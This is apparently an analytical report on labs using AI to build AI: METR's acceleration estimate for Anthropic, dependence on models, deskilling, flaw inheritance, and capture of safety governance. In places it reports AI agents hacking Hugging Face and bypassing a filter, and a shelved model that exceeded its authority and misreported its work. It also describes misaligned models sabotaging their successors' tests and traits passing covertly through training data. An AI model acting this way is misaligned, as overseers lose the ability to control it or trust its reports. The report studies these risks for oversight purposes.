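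OpenAI instead measures agent effort in time. As of November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also cite an Anthropic finding that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. If OpenAI's agents waited that much and its count included the waiting, 5.7 agent workdays would contain only about 1.1 days of activity. Even an agent that never waits may spend its time on unnecessary experiments. Pistillo and colleagues concede that figures like these risk measuring quantity rather than quality, and that their relation to research progress is uncertain.

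### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated whether all this activity was producing better models sooner. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

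The evaluators saw far more than outsiders usually do. Their list, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, records of how efficiently it was used, staff numbers and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per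 cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on which models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 given in the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors'.

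METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI, and suspects that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Interviewees told the evaluators that AI mostly helps researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges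 of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter definition for such claims. Under this definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose all of it and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. But a twelvefold gain in some activities is compatible with METR's estimate. If employees work 12 times faster on steps that used to take 55 per cent of the time, and no faster on the rest, the whole process becomes twice as fast.

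The assessment's greatest weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, so its claim that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety work in one week of July remains unverified. METR disclosed that one evaluator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the evaluator's work.

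Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That danger is real, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not have shown the evidence in confidence to a second group of evaluators.

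There are also reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. thezvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR found that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. The company's August risk report described the gain from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall gain exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that those models had already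 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why partial automation creates pressure for more

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a process helps less and less, because the rest comes to take most of the time. If *a* is the share of the work that goes faster and *s* is how many times faster it goes, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s*)

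Suppose a research project at Calder would take people 100 days. Agents do 90 days' worth of this work ten times faster, in 9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster. The work left to people was 10 per cent of the original project, but it now takes 10 of the 19 days, or about 53 per cent.

Better agents would not help Calder much at this point. Even if they worked 100 times faster than people instead of 10 times, the project would still take 10.9 days. To go much faster, Calder has to automate more of the work people still do, and the gain from automating more rises as less of that work remains.

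| Share of work automated | Overall speed | People's share of the remaining time | Gain in speed from automating 5 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 91% | 9% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 71% | 19% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53% | 31% |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 34% | 45% |

When half of the work is automated, a manager who keeps people on a task that makes up 5 per cent of it gives up a 9 per cent increase in speed. When 95 per cent is automated, keeping people on the last 5 per cent means giving up a 45 per cent increase, five times as much, though the task may be no less important than before. Pistillo and colleagues add that competition makes the sacrifice greater, since laboratories expect an early lead to grow once models help to build their successors.

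This already seems to be happening at Anthropic. The Next Web reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Agents that spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person are another sign of it.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. Calder's agents could start another project while Ines reviews the last one, although a backlog would build up if every project needed her approval. Calder could also hire more reviewers instead of replacing them with agents. If twice as many people shared the remaining work, they would finish it in 5 days and the project would take 14. But good reviewers are scarce, and an agent costs less. Some steps would take just as long either way. For example, an experiment that occupies 10,000 chips for a week takes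 a week whoever designed it.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in its current view.

### What a laboratory would lose without its models

METR's figures allow a rough withdrawal test for Anthropic. If the company is progressing at twice its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, its rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Losing every model would cut its progress by 40 per cent. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the cut would be about 18 per cent, and with the upper figure of 3, about 53 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period and the calculation assumes they could go back to working as they did then.

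A laboratory would rarely lose every model at once. The damage depends on what it can use instead. Suppose, for example, that Calder loses its newest model for three months, and that its pace is measured on a scale where 1 is the pace of people who routinely work without AI.

| What Calder falls back on | Pace | Work done in three months | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost (newest model still running) | 2.0 | 6.0 | – |
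| The previous model | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| People who are used to working without AI | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who are out of practice | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The figures are in months of unaided work. An engineer's understudy shortens the time until a replacement is ready, while an older model is ready at once but does less. The newest model seems almost dispensable as long as Calder trusts the one before it. If Calder has to withdraw both, perhaps because they share a fault, the shortfall more than doubles, and if its engineers are out of practice, it more than triples.

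### The pauses of 2026

The nearest thing to a real withdrawal test came in the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their own models. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

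| Announced | Company | What it stopped | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Stopped in part |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | Not part of this pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments, for several weeks | No sign that it stopped |
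| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Stopped for those models |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. The September pause was the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training bypassed a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said the pause covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", which means running trained models that can use tools. An agent can do little research without tools, so OpenAI's researchers presumably lost the help of their best agents, though they could still use less capable ones.

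Neither company is known to have published how much research it lost. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run, so the August pauses did not delay that release for long, if at all. In November, OpenAI had 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, which suggests that its researchers had either gone back to their best agents by then or managed well with others. The Indian Express reports that training runs for two unreleased Anthropic models finished in August–September and September–October, so Anthropic had continued to train new models while some environments were stopped.

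The pauses are weak evidence of how dependent the laboratories are, because each company chose what to stop and when, and could keep using whatever it had not stopped. A better test would compare work before, during and after a pause and count the tasks that people abandoned. A laboratory could make the same before-and-after comparison for an engineer's absence. OpenAI probably already has most of the records it would need to test a pause this way.

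### Could people take the work back?

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why operators in automated factories and power plants struggle to take over from machines. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people are bad at this kind of watching, because their attention fades within about half an hour when little happens. They also lose the skills they need in an emergency, because the machine normally does the work. Failures are often unusual situations that require more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

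An operator who takes over also has to know what state the plant is in. At a laboratory, this knowledge may be harder to recover than the ability to write code. Suppose Calder's agents have rewritten the training system over a year, and then Calder has to switch them off. Ines may program as well as ever, but to change the system safely, she would first have to read it, and it would be several times larger than the one she knew.

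*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, found signs of this loss of skill in experienced specialists in Poland. It examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres, before and after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before AI was adopted and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a change in which patients were examined without AI could explain part of the fall.

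*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomised trial on whether using AI stops programmers from acquiring skills in the first place. In the trial, 52 mostly junior engineers worked on two tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. Within that group, those who asked the assistant to explain ideas learned much more than those who let it write everything.

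*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. The engineers could hand over up to 20 per cent of their tasks completely to AI, and many worried about losing the deeper skills of writing and criticising code. They also took questions to Claude that they would once have asked a colleague, which left fewer chances to mentor and pass on tacit knowledge. The survey did not measure the engineers' skills. Its 20 per cent figure is also far below the share of work that agents did a year later.

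None of these studies tested people who manage large training runs. Colonoscopy relies on a trained eye, and the programming trial was short. A researcher who directs thirty agents may get better at judging experiments while getting worse at writing them, and laboratories may need judgement more. But judgement would not help her restart a failed training run by hand if agents had restarted the last forty.

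Bainbridge's remedy was to give operators a short period of manual control on every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Calder could have its engineers work without agents one day in ten. Their average pace would fall from 2.0 to 1.9, so Calder would lose the equivalent of 1.2 months of unaided work a year. If this keeps them in practice, they will work at a pace of 1.0 in an outage instead of 0.7, a gain of 0.3 months of unaided work for each month it lasts. Calder would make up this loss only if it had to do without AI for at least four months every year.

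A manager who counts only output will therefore cancel the practice days. The case for keeping them is that Calder's leaders will be less reluctant to switch off a model they distrust if the work can continue without it, and that people who can still do the work are better at noticing a model's mistakes. Most of the benefit goes to people outside Calder.

### How a flaw can pass from one model to the next

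Older models take part in nearly every stage of building new ones. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they write and select training data, help supply the reward signal, create tests for new models and summarise the results. A flaw in an older model could pass to its successor at any of these stages.

Suppose one of Calder's models sometimes reports running tests that it hasn't run. Calder uses this model to mark its successor's answers, and because the old model cannot reliably tell real reports from invented ones, it gives both full marks. The successor can save effort by inventing reports and still get the reward, so training unintentionally strengthens the habit. The old model also writes the successor's evaluations and, without anyone intending it, includes none that compare a report with the log, so the results look excellent.

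Flaws can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards, although the lists contained nothing about animals. Other traits, including harmful ones, could pass in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a laboratory has some protection if it uses another developer's model to produce data, but little if it builds each generation from its own models.

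Pistillo and colleagues worry more about deliberate interference. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt its successor's training and sabotage the tests that would reveal this. In what they call a "misalignment cycle", each generation inherits the problem and is more capable than the last. They present the cycle as a possibility, but they have stronger evidence that laboratories might fail to notice a misaligned model. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

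The number of flaws that build up over successive models depends on how well each one is tested. Suppose every new Calder model inherits the flaws that testers missed in its predecessor and adds four new ones. If testers find 80 per cent of the flaws in each model, the number will settle at five per model. If they find only 20 per cent, because the old model wrote the tests and has the same blind spots, it will eventually settle at twenty. The testers report four flaws per model in both cases, but they miss one in the first and sixteen in the second. Calder could tell the difference only by planting known flaws and counting how many the testers found.

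This calculation treats flaws as separate and equally likely to survive. Real training may remove some by accident, and a more capable successor may detect its predecessor's mistakes. But one flaw in how a model marks answers could affect everything its successor learns.

### Models can be copied, people cannot

Dependence on models has some advantages over dependence on people. A laboratory can keep spare copies of a model's weights, so it need not lose the model the way Calder could lose Ines, to an accident or a job offer. It would also still have the weights if someone stole a copy. Agents leave records of what they did, whereas much of what Ines knows exists only in her head. A laboratory can also give the same task to two models and compare the results, or return to an earlier version if the current one behaves strangely.

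Copies protect a laboratory against losing a model, but they don't help if the model itself is faulty. If Ines makes careless mistakes, her colleagues may still be careful, but a fault in a model is present in all 30,000 of its copies. A laboratory that decides to withdraw the model loses all of them on the same day. The previous version is a safe replacement only if the fault is new. If the fault came from an earlier model, Calder may have to go back several versions, to models that can't handle the software later models have written.

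A competitor's model is less likely to share the fault, so it makes a better backup. But Calder would have to give that model its code and unpublished research, and the competitor could withdraw access to the model. Agents also work within tools, permissions and standing instructions that engineers have adjusted to suit one model. Switching models takes hours if a laboratory has kept those arrangements general and practised the switch, and perhaps months if it has not.

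Records of an agent's work are useful only if somebody can follow them, and agents produce far more of them than people have time to read. An engineer who inherited Ines's work could ask her why she did something. Calder can ask a model the same question, but it may give a plausible explanation that is not the real one.

These advantages depend on preparation. Calder could test each new agent task with a second model from a different developer, keep a short list of tasks that people must still be able to do, and switch its newest model off for a week each year to see what work stops. That week would reduce its annual output by about 1 per cent, even if Ines and her colleagues worked at their unaided pace. Calder would then have a measured result for the withdrawal test before it had to decide urgently whether it could manage without the model.

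## Capture of boards and safety functions

Calder could measure how badly it would cope without its newest model, but nothing would change if the people who received the result preferred to ignore it. Boards, safety teams and outside evaluators exist to act on such findings. The theory of how overseers begin to serve the people they oversee comes from research on government regulators.

### How regulators come to serve an industry

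*The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of capture, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that every American state set in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys. States where the average rail journey was short, so that railways had most to lose, tended to set lower limits, while states with many farm trucks set higher ones. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now associated with the idea.

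Industries often win fights over regulation because each company has more at stake in a rule than any one citizen does. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $10 and earns ten companies $60 million each. The public loses $1 billion and the companies gain only $600 million, but few citizens will spend a week fighting over $10, while each company will hire lobbyists to protect its $60 million.

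Later scholars thought that people had become too quick to allege capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated the industry. He wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it is only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss would ask for an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough.

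New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it, but they think the proof is incomplete even in that case. By Stigler's account, the board had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely, and weak when the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it should. They use "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets rules relaxed or left unenforced, which is the more likely danger at an AI laboratory.

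Overseers can also come to share an industry's outlook without expecting to gain anything. Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. People are more easily persuaded by those they see as part of their own group, look up to or know socially. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new agency to protect consumers. An employee of the bank's regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook him for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

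Cultural capture is very hard to prove because people always have several reasons for what they believe, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. He also accepts that it may not count as capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, for example where the industry's position is a reasonable view of the public interest.

### A test for a body inside a company

Four questions adapt these ideas to a board, committee or safety team:

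1. What is its stated purpose?
2. Has it moved away from that purpose repeatedly?
3. Who gains from the movement?
4. Through what channel could that party have influenced it?

The fourth question requires less evidence than Carpenter and Moss do. An industry has to lobby its regulator, but a company's management often sets the pay, budget and membership of the body that is supposed to check it, and may influence that body without trying. Clear answers to all four questions therefore justify suspicion and a closer look, but proving capture would also require evidence that the channel of influence changed a decision.

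Two other conditions can look like capture to outsiders. Suppose Calder's safety committee used to block models that failed a test for deception, and Calder has now released a model that failed it.

| | What the committee did | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | It approved the model because its members' interests or loyalties had changed | New members or different incentives |
| Honest change of mind | It approved the model because new evidence showed the test was faulty | Nothing, if the evidence is good |
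| Weakness | It objected, and management released the model anyway | More authority |

An honest change of mind should rest on reasons that would persuade someone with nothing at stake. The reasons should also be new, since a fact that everyone knew three years ago can't by itself explain why the rule changed last week. The direction of past changes is informative too. If new evidence is equally likely to support tightening or loosening a rule, a committee that follows the evidence has only a 1 in 64 chance of loosening its rules six times in a row. But if all six changes have the same cause, such as the discovery that one type of model is safer than people thought, they count as little more than one change.

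### OpenAI's move away from limits on profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity without shareholders. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the charity, so that it could sell equity. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to a hundred times their investment, and OpenAI advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law. Returns above the cap were to go to the charity.

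In December 2024, a year after the charity's directors had failed to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The charity would have received shares but lost control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could intervene, and after talks with them OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control.

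The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and removed the ceiling on profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

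OpenAI argued that donations and capped returns could not pay for the computing capacity it needed, and that a successful company would make the Foundation one of the best-funded charities in the world. Both points are reasonable. A charity that could not afford to train frontier models would have had little influence over how others trained them.

OpenAI's tax return for 2023 gave its purpose as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The following year's return mentioned neither safety nor financial return. The new wording alone would be weak evidence of capture, but OpenAI had already loosened its limits on profit in 2019 and was about to remove them. Investors and employees gained from both steps. This influence is unusually well documented, because SoftBank disclosed that a funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20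 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. People who stood to gain from the change had thus made funding depend on it, which comes close to the deliberate action that Carpenter and Moss look for.

The Foundation nevertheless kept its most important powers, partly because two public officials insisted. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, though how weak depends on whether the Foundation's directors would use those powers against a company whose board has largely the same members. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to find at least two directors who are not on the company's board.

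The Foundation's wealth could also bias its directors against safety delays. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity. Unlike Calder's shareholding committee members, the directors would not lose money personally, but they might sincerely believe that a delay was bad for humanity because it left less to give away. The charity already had some interest in profit under the old arrangement, since it was to receive whatever exceeded the ceiling, but now every change in the company's value affects its wealth.

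### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing capacity the company had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

The promise covered only 20 per cent of the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, the team would get 2 per cent. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes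 been "struggling for compute". Sutskever had left days earlier, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that safety work would be part of all of them.

By this test, the team itself was clearly weak rather than captured, because its leaders kept asking for the resources to do their job and left when they did not get them. If the team had changed its advice to suit the product groups, that would have suggested capture. OpenAI's explanation is a reasonable view of how to organise safety work, since a separate team is easy for others to ignore. But moving the researchers does not explain why they lacked chips beforehand.

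The directors who should have made management keep its promise are better candidates for capture. If they knew that the team was not getting its chips and accepted this because new products needed the chips more, it would be clear what had shifted and who benefited. If nobody told them, they were uninformed rather than captured. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the minutes are private.

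Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign although he believed his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI stopped enforcing the terms. Such agreements discourage people who have left a safety team from describing what happened inside it, when they would otherwise be most free to do so.

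### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed increasingly dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards each would require, and it committed the company to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. A comprehensive rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, the company committed to publishing plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

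Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. If the most careful laboratory stops, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one may have less influence over them once it falls behind.

A person with no shares in Anthropic could accept this argument, so Anthropic may have honestly changed its mind. But the argument was not new, since Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and its 2024 policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's stronger point is that it had hoped its example would lead to regulation and similar promises elsewhere, and by 2026 it could see that this had mostly not happened.

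Anthropic had made at least one earlier change in the same direction. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard for models of that class so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Two changes are too few to establish a pattern, but both made it easier for the company to keep its promises without slowing down.

Anthropic's shareholders, including founders and employees who helped write the policy, gained from the 2026 change. The policy required the board to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares. The trustees' advice would therefore be the most useful evidence of whether the decision was captured by financial interest. Capture becomes much less likely if they supported the change for reasons they could defend in public. If they opposed it and the board went ahead, the Trust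 was weak. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing what the trustees recommended.

Anthropic's partial pause in August 2026 counts slightly in its favour, because the old pledge no longer applied, but Anthropic gave up much less than it would have in a general pause. A promise to stop is most valuable in a close race, when stopping means giving up a lot, but the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise in that situation.

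### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes this as a rare case of a large developer withholding a model on safety grounds.

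GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI had also made it less "lazy", or less inclined to give up on hard tasks, which makes a model more likely to go beyond what its user authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work.

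The safety function did its job. Calder's committee approved all twelve launches it considered, so it has never given outsiders comparable evidence. How strongly a single refusal suggests independence depends on who the release would have harmed. Suppose an observer thinks a committee like Calder's is equally likely to be captured or independent, and that an independent committee would refuse a faulty model 40 per cent of the time. If a captured committee would refuse only 2 per cent of the time, one refusal raises the chance that the committee is independent from 50 to 95 per cent. But if the fault would also annoy customers, even a captured committee might refuse 30 per cent of the time, and the chance rises only to 57 per cent.

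GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were partly of the second kind. Companies do not want to pay for an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under investigation after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. But Anthropic was competing for the same business customers, and the decision meant OpenAI lost the chance to present its best new model at its own conference.

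OpenAI's later releases make the shelving harder to interpret. A month later it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it said was more likely than an earlier Terra model to stay within scope and admit what it had failed to do (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

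Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, GPT-6.2 fails more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles it met when it describes its work. In early tests, it was also worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the model refuses and was still investigating the omissions when it released the model.

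Poor communication with users was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may have lowered its standard within two months. But the earlier model's faults may have been much worse, or leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than inventing a result. Scores for the two models on the same tests would show which explanation is right. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the weakness, since a company trying to hide a lower standard would have had good reason to leave it out.

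### Does shared ownership wear down every safeguard?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general explanation for cases like these. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of publicly traded companies to give up their social aims. Suppose a share in a clean company is worth $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A sole owner who valued a clear conscience at $50 a share would refuse. A small shareholder with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome feels almost no responsibility for it however she votes, so she takes the extra $10. Directors who foresee this may start to pollute before any bidder arrives.

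OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to protect the board from profit-seeking shareholders. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong group. Private laboratories had few ordinary shareholders, but they gave equity to employees and to suppliers such as Microsoft, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders want profit as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or chips.

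In 2019 OpenAI had to pay staff in equity because, like other start-ups, it had little else to offer. That is much less true of a company with Anthropic's cash reserves. Large laboratories could now pay more in salary and less in shares, but they still offer shares because competitors do and because the shares have made people rich.

A second premise is that owning equity makes people favour risk. Suppose a Calder engineer holds $2 million in shares, and a launch would raise their value by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that makes them worthless. On average, she gains nearly $200,000 from the possible rise and loses $20,000 from the possible disaster. Her shares give her a reason to oppose the launch only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 9 per cent, and this calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. But equity doesn't determine how each person will act, because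 people have other motives. Kokotajlo risked most of his wealth to keep his right to speak, and employees who have pledged their shares to charity may judge a launch partly by what it does to the world.

The evidence for the third premise, that employees and suppliers have more leverage than shareholders, is strongest for employees. OpenAI's employees showed their leverage in November 2023. The chapter also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. That is less true now that OpenAI has other suppliers.

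The chapter is also right that the original structures did little to restrain employees. Anthropic's 2026 charter even gives employees votes they can use against the Trust. OpenAI's Foundation can appoint any directors it likes, but nothing in the new arrangement prevents staff from threatening to leave again.

The chapter concludes from these premises that drift may be inevitable, although its account of what happened inside OpenAI is admittedly speculative. Competition for money and talent makes drift likely, but inevitability is a much stronger claim. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it, as is the partial retreat of May 2025, which happened because public officials outside the company's ownership had a say. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which decisions would count against it. Good candidates would be repeated decisions by a laboratory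 to give up large profits for the sake of outsiders, with no customers complaining and no regulator watching.

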